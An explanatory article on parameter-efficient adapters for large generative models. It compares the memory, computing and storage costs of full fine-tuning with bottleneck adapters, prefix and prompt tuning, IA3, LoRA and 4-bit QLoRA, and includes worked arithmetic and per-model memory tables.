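# Parameter-efficient adapters for large generative models: what they save and what they lose

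## What does it take to fine-tune a large generator in full?

A generator is a model that produces text, images or video. A few companies and research groups train large generators from scratch, at great expense and on very broad data, and many other people then adapt them to something narrower, such as a hospital's correspondence or one illustrator's style. The direct way to do this is full fine-tuning, which is further training in which every number inside the model may change. A less demanding way is to train an adapter, a small set of new numbers added alongside the original ones, which stay fixed. Adapters are popular in large part because full fine-tuning takes so many computing resources. Memory is the first obstacle, because a training step that does not fit in memory cannot run at all.

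### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A generator is a long chain of layers, and most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices. A weight matrix W is a rectangular grid of numbers. It turns an input list of numbers x, which might represent a word in its context, into an output list y = Wx. Each number in y is a weighted sum of all the numbers in x, and W holds the weights.

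The weight matrices in these models are large. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models, describes a version with 8 billion parameters. It has 32 layers, which pass lists of 4,096 numbers from one to the next, and each layer widens its list to 14,336 numbers internally. A matrix that widens the list has 4,096 × 14,336 entries, or about 58.7 million. Each layer has three matrices of that size. Across all 32 layers, these matrices hold about 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion parameters. (A parameter is any number that training sets. Nearly all parameters are weights, and people use the two words interchangeably.) Image and video generators have different inputs and outputs, and many work by removing random noise in steps, but they too consist mostly of weight matrices.

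A model's weights start out random, and pretraining sets them by having the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, and up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for the largest model in the family. A year later, Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B, which is similar in size to the small Llama, on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025).

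Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Developers do much of this themselves before release, in a stage called post-training, to turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. Outsiders can then fine-tune it further. A fine-tuning run repeats the same basic step as a pretraining run, but far fewer times.

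### One training step

*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a training guide from Hugging Face, divides each training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update.

In the forward pass, the model runs a batch of examples through its layers and outputs predictions. A loss function then computes a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For text, the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct next token.

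The backward pass starts from the loss and works back to the first layer. For every weight being trained, it computes a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. For a matrix W in y = Wx, the gradient is the product of the error signal that arrives at y and the input x. The computer must therefore keep x from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches that layer. These saved intermediate results are called activations.

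Last comes the update, which moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest rule subtracts a small multiple of the gradient. Most large models use something more elaborate, and the usual choice is the algorithm in *Adam* (2014), which keeps two running averages for every weight. With g for the current gradient, they are

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

where β₁ and β₂ are constants a little below 1. The weight then moves by an amount proportional to m/√v, after a small correction for the fact that both averages start at zero. A weight whose gradients keep pointing the same way takes a full-sized step; if they keep changing sign, m stays near zero and the weight hardly moves. The two averages are the optimiser state. They have to survive from one step to the next, unlike the activations, which pile up during the forward pass and drain away during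 the backward pass as the gradients build up.

### The memory sum

The memory all this needs depends on how many bits are used to store each number. Using 16 bits (two bytes) instead of 32 halves the memory and speeds up multiplication, but makes rounding coarser. The standard compromise is mixed-precision training, which uses 16-bit numbers for the forward and backward passes and 32-bit numbers where rounding would do harm.

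Rounding to 16 bits does the most harm to the weights, because a single update is usually tiny compared with the weight it changes. In bfloat16, the most common 16-bit format for this work, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 therefore gives 1, and a thousand such updates in a row leave the weight unchanged. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017) found the same problem with an older 16-bit format in *Mixed Precision Training*. Their Mandarin speech recogniser matched its 32-bit results when they kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights and applied the updates to that copy. When they updated the 16-bit weights directly, the recogniser's accuracy fell by 80% in relative terms.

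With a master copy and Adam, the sum for a model of 8 billion parameters comes out as follows.

| In memory | Bytes per parameter | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 64 GB |
| Total before activations | 16 | 128 GB |

Running the model takes only the 16 GB in the first row, plus some working space. An H100 has 80 GB, so one chip can easily run this model but cannot hold the training state. Adam's averages make up half of the total.

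Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) used this count in *ZeRO* to explain why GPT-2, whose 1.5 billion weights take up 3 GB, needed at least 24 GB to train. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) still apply it as a rule of thumb in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* and get the same 128 GB. The AI company Thinking Machines says in *LoRA Without Regret* that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

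Sixteen bytes per parameter is a convention, and other recipes need considerably more or less. Some software keeps the gradients in 32 bits too, which makes 20 bytes per parameter and 160 GB for the 8-billion model. *MegaTrain* (2026) leaves out the separate master copy and counts 12 bytes. That may be reasonable for many fine-tuning jobs, since according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) short runs with large updates often work in bfloat16 alone. *BitSparse* (2026) has the lowest of these counts, at 4 bytes per parameter, or 32 GB, which would fit easily on an H100. It assumes 16-bit numbers throughout, an optimiser with one running average instead of two, and software that uses each gradient as soon as it is ready and then discards it. The memory an adapter saves therefore depends a good deal on which version of full fine-tuning it replaces.

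The training state can also be kept in cheaper memory. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SlideDP*, keep the master copy and Adam's averages in the computer's ordinary memory and pass the layers through the graphics chips a few at a time. They fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model in full on four RTX 4090s, which are consumer cards. The machine still has to hold the state, which at 16 bytes per parameter takes about 1.15 terabytes, far more than an ordinary desktop has.

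Activations come on top, and they are harder to pin down because they depend on the data as well as the model. Hugging Face estimates them, in bytes, as

L · s · b · h · (34 + 5 · a · s/h)

for L layers, b sequences of s tokens each, lists of h numbers between layers, and a attention heads (attention being the part of a layer that compares each token with the others). With the dimensions of the 8-billion Llama, one sequence of 512 tokens takes around 4 GB and one of 4,096 tokens takes around 104 GB. These are rough figures, since the formula assumes a slightly older layer design, and the second is too pessimistic for current software. Nearly all of the growth comes from the last term, which covers the comparisons in attention, and modern programs recompute those during the backward pass instead of storing them. Without that term the longer sequence needs about 18 GB.

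The same trick works for other activations. The training program discards most of them, keeps a few as checkpoints, and reruns parts of the forward pass when the backward pass needs the missing ones. For GPT-2, with 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that this cuts activation memory from 60 GB to about 8 GB and adds a third more computation.

### What comes out, and who can do it

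When training ends, the gradients, optimiser state and activations can be discarded, but the new weights have to be kept. Because training could change every weight, each fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model needs another 16 GB file, however slight the change in behaviour. Ten versions for ten customers fill 160 GB of disk. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, mentions storing a whole checkpoint for every task as one of the things adapters avoid. Serving the ten versions is also awkward, since a computer that answers for all of them needs ten separate models available. Saving only the difference from the original weights does not by itself reduce the storage needed, because the difference also has 8 billion entries.

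Full fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights, because the backward pass runs through the weight matrices. Someone who can only type prompts into a website cannot compute a gradient. Open weights are weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Meta released Llama 3 this way, under its own licence, in both pretrained and post-trained versions. Li and colleagues observe that few organisations can afford pretraining at the largest scale, which leaves an open-weight model as the accessible starting point for everyone else.

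The alternative is a hosted training service. The company that owns the model keeps the weights on its own machines, trains the model on examples the customer uploads, and runs the resulting model for the customer. By the middle of 2023, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all offered this for some of their models. A hosted service lets the owner look at the examples, refuse a job or withdraw the result later, which nobody can do once open weights have been downloaded.

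### How much has to change?

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) collect the figures for two models whose developers published their training data. Olmo 3 7B was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens and post-trained on 45 billion, a ratio of about 130 to 1. SmolLM3, a smaller model, was pretrained on 8 trillion tokens and post-trained on 37.5 billion, a ratio of more than 200 to 1. Few outsiders would attempt post-training on the scale these developers did. A 2023 study they cite found that a thousand good examples could make a pretrained model follow instructions well. At a page each, a thousand examples come to a few megabytes of text.

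Thinking Machines writes that it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to record what can be learned from a gigabit or a megabit of data. If fine-tuning adds so little information, perhaps a few million numbers could describe the change, and training could leave the model's billions of existing weights as they are. Adapters are based on this idea. The most widely used kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), builds the change to each large matrix from two thin ones.

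Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea before LoRA existed. They took RoBERTa-Large, a language model with a few hundred million weights, and replaced ordinary fine-tuning with

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

where θ₀ is the full set of pretrained weights, z is a short list of trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random rule that spreads the short list across all the weights. Then they looked for the shortest z that still reached 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. For judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, about 200 numbers were enough. A similar task with pairs of questions, and roughly a hundred times as many training examples, took about 800. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to adapt a very large one. But these are yes-or-no tasks,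 on which even guessing earns a fair score, and the missing 10% might matter a lot to somebody who has to use the result. Writing a page of text or drawing a picture could easily demand more.

More recently, Vergara-Browne and colleagues studied language models that write out their answers. They measured the size of everything needed to adapt a model to a task, whether a prompt, compressed training examples or adapter weights. About 150 kilobytes raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from below 30% to 78% on grade-school maths problems. A little over a megabyte was enough for each of their three models to reach its best score on following simple formatting instructions. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who compressed the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per weight with little loss. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that would be 1 GB instead of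 16, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues think even this overstates how much fine-tuning adds.

Their results are mixed. All these sizes are upper limits, because a shorter recipe might exist, and some of the smallest involve only a well-chosen prompt and no training. Even if a change has a small description, training a small module may not produce it. When they adapted the pretrained SmolLM3 to the same maths problems, its score levelled off only at around 6.2 GB, roughly the size of the entire model.

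## How is a small trainable module added to a frozen model?

Because the base model's weights are frozen, the module's trainable parameters have to act on something else, such as the input, the activations passed between layers, or the output of a weight matrix. This choice affects how many parameters have to be trained and whether the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

The training step itself hardly changes. Both passes still run through the whole model, adapter included, but the update moves only the adapter's numbers.

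### Inside a transformer block

Most large language models, and many recent image and video generators, are transformers. Each transformer layer, also called a block, has two parts.

The first part is attention, which brings information from other tokens into each token's list of numbers. Three weight matrices turn that list into a query, a key and a value. In a language model that writes from left to right, the block scores the token's query against its own key and the keys of the tokens before it, converts the scores into proportions that sum to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, turns the mixture back into a list of the original length.

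The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each token separately. It expands the token's list of numbers, applies a nonlinearity (a simple function such as setting negative numbers to zero), and shrinks the list again.

A skip connection around each part adds the part's input to its output. Attention and the feed-forward network therefore each add a correction to a running list of numbers, which passes from block to block.

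### Bottleneck adapters

In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) wanted a cloud service to be able to add new tasks as customers brought them, without storing another whole model for each task or affecting earlier ones. Image-recognition researchers had already tried inserting small trainable layers into a frozen network, adding about 11% to the parameter count per task. Houlsby and colleagues made the inserted layers much smaller by giving them a narrow middle, or bottleneck.

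Their adapter takes a list h of d numbers and computes

h ← h + W_up f(W_down h)

W_down projects the d numbers in h to m numbers, where m is much smaller than d. The function f is a nonlinearity, and W_up projects the result back to d numbers, which the adapter adds to the original h. Each projection also adds a trainable constant to each of its outputs, so an adapter has 2md + d + m trainable numbers. BERT-Large, the language model in the main test, has 24 blocks and d = 1,024. With m = 64, one adapter has 132,160 trainable numbers, and two per block come to 6.3 million, or about 2% of the model.

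One of the two adapters follows attention and the other follows the feed-forward network. Each acts on that part's output just before the skip connection adds it to the running list. Houlsby and colleagues also trained the block's normalisation settings, which keep the lists at a steady scale, and a new final layer for choosing among the task's possible answers.

The "h +" in the equation matters most at the start of training. The projections begin as random numbers close to zero, so the adapter's correction is tiny and the adapter starts near the identity, the function that returns its input. Large random corrections in 48 places would scramble the lists that later blocks learned to use during pretraining. Houlsby and colleagues tested starting values of many sizes and found that results held steady when the typical size was below about 0.01 and got worse when it was much larger. They warn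 that a model that starts too far from the identity may fail to train.

Each trained adapter has only a small effect on its own. When Houlsby and colleagues removed the adapters from any single block of a trained model, its score fell by at most 2%. When they removed all the adapters, the model did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

Bottleneck adapters are still in use. *Beyond End-to-End* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on them in a method for training a shared language model on many people's mobile devices without moving anyone's data off their device.

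### Prefix tuning and prompt tuning

A prompt can change what a model does without changing its weights. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) give the example of putting "Barack" in front, which makes the model far more likely to continue with "Obama". A good prompt for a harder task may be difficult to find, though, and gradients are little help in choosing words, because words can't be adjusted in small steps. Li and Liang therefore replaced the words with numbers that training could adjust smoothly.

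Prefix tuning puts a few imaginary tokens, which don't represent words, in front of the input. In every block, their keys and values are trainable numbers, and the real tokens attend to them as they would to earlier text. Training the prefix directly was unstable, so Li and Liang generated it from a smaller table of numbers through an extra feed-forward network, trained both, and discarded the network at the end. For turning tables of data into sentences with GPT-2, a prefix of about 250,000 numbers, or roughly 0.1% of the model, was enough. That figure counts only what has to be kept after training.

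Prompt tuning is simpler. Before the first block, a language model looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents it. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a few extra embeddings in front of the input and trained only those. The 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, has embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so a five-token prompt has only 20,480 trainable numbers. Their usual 100-token prompt has 409,600.

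The extra embeddings can start as random numbers or as copies of real words' embeddings. Starting from the names of the possible answers helped the smaller T5 models, but the starting point made no difference at 11 billion parameters. With either prefix tuning or prompt tuning, training generally doesn't start close to the frozen model's original behavior, because the real tokens attend to the new positions from the first step.

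Li and colleagues point out that those positions also lengthen the context and enlarge the cache where a running model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens. Adding more positions does not always help. When Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tried both methods on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in *LoRA*, performance dropped sharply beyond 256 trained embeddings or 32 prefix positions. They suspect that a long run of artificial tokens makes the input too different from the pretraining data.

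### IA3

Another way to adapt a model is just to scale some of its activations up and others down. Liu, Tam and colleagues proposed this in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022), a year after LoRA, and named it IA3, for "Infused Adapter by Inhibiting and Amplifying Inner Activations".

IA3 trains three lists of multipliers in each block, which scale the keys, the values, and the widened list inside the feed-forward network, entry by entry. All the multipliers start at 1, so the model is unchanged at first. A multiplier of 1.5 increases its entry by half, and a multiplier of 0 removes it. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, where keys and values have 1,024 numbers each and the widened list has 14,336, this would take 16,384 multipliers per block, or about 524,000 in all. The multipliers can only strengthen or weaken what the frozen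 matrices already compute, because they cannot mix one entry with another.

Liu and colleagues wanted a single batch to be able to contain requests for many different tasks. IA3 makes this easy because the computer can multiply each request's activations by its own task's multipliers while all the requests share the same frozen matrices. If the model has only one task, the multipliers can be merged into the weights, because multiplying the first row of W by 1.5 beforehand gives the same result as multiplying the first entry of Wx by 1.5.

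Liu and colleagues are right that IA3 need not slow the model, because its feed-forward multipliers can be merged into the columns of the next matrix. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to adapter methods, counts these multipliers as permanent extra computation, presumably because a nonlinearity separates them from the preceding matrix.

### LoRA

LoRA changes the weight matrices themselves, though indirectly. Hu and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, replace a frozen matrix W with

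W' = W + (α/r)BA

where A and B are trainable. If W takes in k numbers and puts out d, it has d rows and k columns. A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added, but its rank is at most r. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary.) Usually r is far smaller than d or k.

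During training, the computer multiplies the input x by W as usual. It also multiplies x by A to get r numbers, multiplies those by B to get d numbers, scales them by α/r, and adds them to Wx, so it never needs to build BA. LoRA looks much like a bottleneck adapter, but it has no nonlinearity in the middle and works alongside a weight matrix rather than after one.

A square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, A and B have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the original. In general, for a d × k matrix, LoRA at rank r trains r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k, so at a fixed rank the proportion falls as the matrix grows. It is 0.50% for the feed-forward matrices in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which have 58.7 million entries each. Adapting all seven matrices in each of that model's 32 layers at rank 16 takes about 42 million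 trainable numbers.

**A small example.** Suppose W has the rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the input is x = (1, 2, 1). The frozen matrix gives

Wx = (3, 2, 3)

With LoRA at r = 1 and α = 2, A is a single row of three random numbers, say (0.3, −0.8, 1.1), and B is a single column of three zeros. Then Ax = 0.3 − 1.6 + 1.1 = −0.2. Multiplying −0.2 by the zeros in B gives (0, 0, 0), so the output is still (3, 2, 3).

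Suppose training moves A to (1, −1, 2) and B to (1, 0, −2). The same input now gives

Ax = 1 − 2 + 2 = 1

BAx = (1, 0, −2)

W'x = (3, 2, 3) + 2 × (1, 0, −2) = (5, 2, −1)

At rank 1, every change this adapter makes to the output is a multiple of (1, 0, −2), the column in B. The row in A determines the multiple for each input. For the input (1, 1, 0), Ax is zero, so the adapter doesn't change the output. A second row in A and a second column in B would add another direction of change, and the new row would determine its multiple. The adapter has six trainable numbers instead of nine, a slight saving because the matrix is so small.

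**How it starts.** The zeros in B leave the model exactly unchanged at the first step, and the random numbers in A allow training to begin. With g for the error signal that arrives at the output, the gradients are

for B: (α/r) g(Ax)ᵀ

for A: (α/r) Bᵀgxᵀ

B starts at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero, so the first step changes only B. From the second step on, both can change. If A also started at zero, both gradients would stay at zero. Hu and colleagues drew A from a normal distribution. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the documentation for a popular adapter library, gives a uniform distribution as the default for A, again with zeros for B.

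The constant α scales the adapter's change to W, so for given A and B, doubling α doubles the change. Hu and colleagues found that with Adam, adjusting α is roughly equivalent to adjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They therefore kept α fixed.

Dividing by r keeps the update's strength comparable when the rank changes. BA is a sum of r pieces, each made from one column of B and one row of A, so dividing by r turns the sum into an average. Thinking Machines shows that the expected first change to the weights is then the same at every rank. Early in training, the learning curves for different ranks were so close that its researchers worried a bug was causing the program to ignore the rank, but the curves separated later.

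**Which matrices to adapt.** LoRA can be applied to any weight matrix. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, usually the ones for queries and values, and froze the feed-forward network to keep things simple and the adapter small. Hugging Face's library still starts with queries and values by default, but a single setting extends LoRA to all the linear layers, as has become common. (Which choice works best is a separate question.)

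In a mixture-of-experts model, a block has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Adding adapters to these networks also requires deciding whether the experts share them. NVIDIA's *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning (PEFT)*, the documentation for its training software, describes several arrangements. The experts can share one adapter, each can have its own, or they can share one of the adapter's two thin matrices and keep separate copies of the other.

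When each expert has its own adapter, practitioners usually lower the rank. Thinking Machines trained a Qwen3 model that uses eight experts per token, and gave each expert's adapter an eighth of the total rank, so a total rank of 32 would give each expert rank 4. This keeps the ratio of LoRA parameters to original parameters the same in the experts as elsewhere in the model. Hugging Face says its library computes the LoRA contribution for every expert even when a token needs only a few, which can slow the model considerably.

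### Why should a low rank be enough?

LoRA can only produce changes of rank r or less, and a useful change may not have that form. Hu and colleagues proposed that useful changes usually do. They described such changes as having a low "intrinsic rank", by analogy with the intrinsic dimension that Aghajanyan and colleagues had measured for fine-tuning.

The method for measuring how many random directions of change a task needs comes from *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and repeated this measurement as training progressed. The number of directions needed for later tasks fell steadily, even though the model had not seen those tasks. They interpreted this as evidence that pretraining builds a compact description of language, so that specifying a new task takes little additional information.

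A low intrinsic dimension makes LoRA more plausible, but it does not imply that the weight change has low rank. Multiplying every entry of W by one adjustable factor, such as 1.01, uses a single free number, yet the resulting change has the same rank as W, which is usually as high as possible. Conversely, a rank-1 change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can involve 8,192 free numbers. The random directions in the earlier experiments would generally have given high-rank changes, so LoRA's low-rank assumption had to be tested separately.

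Hu and colleagues tested different ranks when adapting GPT-3's query and value matrices. Accuracy barely differed between rank 1 and rank 64: it was 73.4% and 73.5% at writing database queries, and 91.3% and 91.4% at judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also compared the A matrices from a rank-8 run and a rank-64 run. The strongest direction was largely the same in both, while most of the other directions had little in common and may have been noise.

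In one of GPT-3's middle layers, the rank-4 update to the query matrix W mostly strengthened directions that were already present in W but weak. It amplified them by a factor of about 21. This fits the view that fine-tuning brings out abilities the model already has.

These results compare LoRA only with LoRA, on tasks close to what GPT-3 had already learned. They show that a small r was enough for those tasks, but not that full fine-tuning would itself have made a low-rank change. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small r to work for every task. They note that if a task were in a language absent from the base model's pretraining data, retraining the whole model could certainly do better.

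Later work has also slightly weakened the analogy with intrinsic dimension. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that the usual estimate depends on the training algorithm and on how close to full performance the result must be. In its experiments on small networks, removing most of the weights and fine-tuning the rest often took fewer trainable parameters than training along random directions. The number of parameters a task needs therefore depends partly on how they can change the model, and no single figure determines the right rank.

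### Merging, swapping and speed

After training, the computer can calculate W' and store it in place of W, a step called merging. In the small example, the merged matrix has the rows (3, −2, 6), (0, 1, 0) and (−3, 5, −8). Multiplying it by (1, 2, 1) gives (5, 2, −1), as before, but in a single multiplication. The merged matrix is the same size as the original, so the model runs at its original speed.

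To switch a merged model to another task, the operator can subtract the current adapter's scaled BA and add the new one's. With 16-bit weights, rounding may prevent the subtraction from restoring W exactly, so it is safer to keep a clean copy of W. The operator can also leave the adapters unmerged, and Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes how to load, switch and delete them on one base model. Thinking Machines notes that a server can keep many LoRA adapters in memory and answer requests for several of them in the same batch, which current serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang support. A merged model cannot do this, because its merged matrices contain one particular adapter. An operator therefore has to choose between the full speed of a merged model and the flexibility of separate adapters, which add two thin multiplications for every adapted matrix.

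Bottleneck adapters cannot be merged into the frozen weights, because no single matrix can reproduce their nonlinearity. They must stay in the model as extra steps. These steps involve very little arithmetic, but each must run after the part of the model before it and finish before the next part can start. A graphics chip is fast because it does thousands of multiplications at once, so running very small operations one after another leaves much of it idle.

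Hu and colleagues measured the delay that adapters add to GPT-2 Medium, a model of about 355 million parameters, on a single graphics card. A forward pass on one sequence of 128 tokens took 19.8 milliseconds without adapters or with merged LoRA. It took 23.9 milliseconds (20.7% longer) with one bottleneck adapter per block, and 25.8 milliseconds (30.3% longer) with the original design, which has two. With adapters of the same total size and 16 sequences of 256 tokens, the added delay fell to 5.0% and 8.4%, because the larger batch kept the graphics card busier.

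Bottleneck adapters therefore slow a model most when it answers one person at a time, as it might on a personal computer, and much less on a busy server. Hu and colleagues add that the problem grows when a model is split across several chips, because each added layer can require another round of communication between them. The test is from 2021 and used a model that is small by today's standards, so the percentages may not hold for current generative models, but the adapters still add extra steps.

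| Design | What training sets | Where it sits | Can it be merged? | Cost when the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck adapter | Two small projections with a nonlinearity between them | After attention and after the feed-forward network | No | Extra steps in sequence |
| Prefix tuning | Keys and values for imaginary tokens | In the attention part of every block | No | Longer context and larger cache |
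| Prompt tuning | Embeddings for imaginary tokens | In front of the input | No | Longer context and larger cache |
| IA3 | Three lists of multipliers per block | On the keys, values and widened feed-forward list | Yes | None if merged; otherwise a few cheap multiplications |
| LoRA | Two thin matrices for each adapted matrix | Alongside any weight matrix | Yes | None if merged; otherwise two thin multiplications per adapted matrix |

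## How much memory, computing and storage do adapters save?

Adapters save a great deal of storage and a good deal of memory, but much less computing. The frozen weights must still stay in memory during training, and every training example must still pass through them. But each new version of the model doesn't need its own saved copy of those weights.

### Memory

Full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter Llama takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB, not counting activations. Only two of the 16 bytes hold the weight itself, and a frozen weight doesn't need the other 14. With an adapter, only the adapter's parameters need all 16 bytes.

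Thinking Machines counts 0.70 billion trainable numbers in a rank-256 LoRA on all layers of this model. LoRA's size is proportional to its rank, so a rank-16 LoRA has about 44 million. The seven matrices in each layer account for 42 million of these, and an adapter on the final matrix, which scores every possible next token, would account for the rest. At 16 bytes each, the 44 million numbers take 0.7 GB. Adding 16 GB of frozen weights brings the total to 16.7 GB, which leaves some room for activations on a 24 GB consumer card.

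By this count, adapters can cut memory by at most a factor of eight, because the frozen weights still take two of the original 16 bytes per parameter. Even an adapter with a single trainable number would need the 16 GB that those weights occupy.

The proportions are much the same for larger models. In *LoRAFusion*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025) estimate that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 needs 1,120 GB of memory for full fine-tuning and 142 GB for rank-16 LoRA. Without counting activations, full fine-tuning would therefore take fourteen H100s and LoRA would take two. By the same arithmetic, a model with a trillion parameters would need 16 terabytes for full fine-tuning and a little over 2 terabytes with an adapter. Thinking Machines says that LoRA training needs only slightly more hardware than running the model.

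Hu and colleagues reported a smaller memory saving on GPT-3 in 2021, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB, a factor of about 3.4. Their adapter was too small to explain the difference, but their baseline used less memory per parameter, only about 7 bytes for each of GPT-3's 175 billion.

### Training on a 4-bit base model

Once most of the training state is gone, quantisation can save more memory by storing each frozen weight in fewer bits. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier quantisation methods worked for running a model but broke down in training. Its method keeps the base model frozen in 4 bits and trains 16-bit LoRA matrices alongside it.

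Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the choice of values matters. The program splits each matrix into blocks of 64 weights and divides every weight in a block by the largest absolute value there, which puts them all between −1 and 1. It then replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 fixed levels. These levels are closer together near zero because pretrained weights roughly follow a bell curve and most of them are small. If the largest absolute value in a block is 0.1, a weight of −0.05 becomes −0.5 after division. The nearest level is about −0.525, so the program later recovers the weight as about −0.0525.

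Each block also needs its scale, the number its weights were divided by. A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, which is a lot for a four-bit weight. Dettmers and colleagues therefore quantised the scales as well, which reduced this overhead to 0.127 bits per weight. On a 65-billion-parameter model, this saves about 3 GB.

When a layer multiplies by one of its matrices in the forward or backward pass, the program converts that matrix back to bfloat16 and does the multiplication in 16 bits. If a long sequence causes a spike in memory use, the program can also move the optimiser state to the computer's main memory until the update needs it.

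For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the sum now looks like this.

| In memory, before activations | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA on a 4-bit base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's weights | 16 GB | 16 GB | 4.1 GB |
| Adapter's weights | none | 0.1 GB | 0.1 GB |
| Gradients, master copy and optimiser state | 112 GB | 0.6 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Total | 128 GB | 16.7 GB | 4.8 GB |

The last column is slightly optimistic because it assumes every weight is in 4 bits. Dettmers and colleagues found that the 4-bit version of a 7-billion-parameter model took 5 GB by itself.

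In 2023, "QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" reported training a 65-billion-parameter Llama in less than 48 GB of memory, compared with more than 780 GB for ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning. Training took 24 hours on one professional graphics card. A 33-billion-parameter version took less than 12 hours on a consumer card. These were among the largest models that anyone could download at the time. The largest generators no longer fit on a single card, since a model with a trillion parameters would take about half a terabyte even at 4 bits per parameter.

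Dettmers and colleagues report that LoRA on a quantised model trains no more slowly than 16-bit full fine-tuning. It does more work than ordinary LoRA, though, because it repeatedly converts the weights to 16 bits. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for HAR* (2025), which adapted small transformers to recognise people's activities from motion sensors, LoRA generally trained more slowly on a quantised model than on an unquantised one.

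### Activations are still there

The totals so far leave out activations, which an adapter does little to reduce. Freezing a matrix W removes the need to store its input x for computing W's gradient, but LoRA still needs x to compute the gradient for A. Lowering the rank doesn't shrink x, which is a full-length vector for every token.

Tenison, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces*, broke down the memory used in LoRA training of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The frozen weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, took 4.9 GB. The adapter's weights, gradients and optimiser state, which scale with the number of trained parameters, came to about 90 MB. By the paper's estimates, activations took around 3.6 GB for sequences of 512 tokens and around 36 GB for sequences of 5,120. At the longer length, activations needed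 about 400 times as much memory as the adapter's weights, gradients and optimiser state.

A method that trains fewer parameters can even use more memory. In the same study, IA3, which learns only multipliers, trained about 0.01% of the model's parameters, against 0.45% for LoRA, but used slightly more memory on a set of commonsense reasoning tasks (19.8 GB against 19.1 GB). A multiplier's gradient depends on the activation it scales, so the program must keep those activations for every token, including the widened lists inside the feed-forward networks. Prefix tuning and prompt tuning used a quarter to a third less memory than LoRA, but they scored around 40% on these tasks, where LoRA scored 76%.

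Checkpointing saves far more memory than a smaller adapter would. It cut Tenison and colleagues' estimate for the 5,120-token sequences from 36 GB to about 2 GB. They also designed an adapter that averages a whole sequence into one list of numbers before its own computation, so its internal activations don't grow with the text. At 1,024 tokens, it used 23% less total memory than LoRA. Accuracy was similar on most of their tasks, but training was somewhat slower and its conversation summaries were worse.

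Wu and colleagues found almost the opposite balance. When they trained bottleneck adapters on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, training took 27.1 GB of memory, of which the frozen weights made up 91.2%, activations 6.9% and the adapters 1.9%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the weights' share was 94.1%. They want to train on phones, which typically have 4 to 12 GB, and conclude that methods aimed at activations or adapter size can't reduce memory use enough.

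The two results are compatible because activations grow with the length and number of training texts, while the weights take the same space whatever the data. Wu and colleagues' figures imply nearly 4 bytes per weight, so 16-bit storage would roughly halve the memory used by the weights, the largest item. It makes sense to quantise the weights first when the model is large and the texts are short, and to start with checkpointing when the texts are long. Reducing the adapter rank from 16 to 8 would save little memory in either case.

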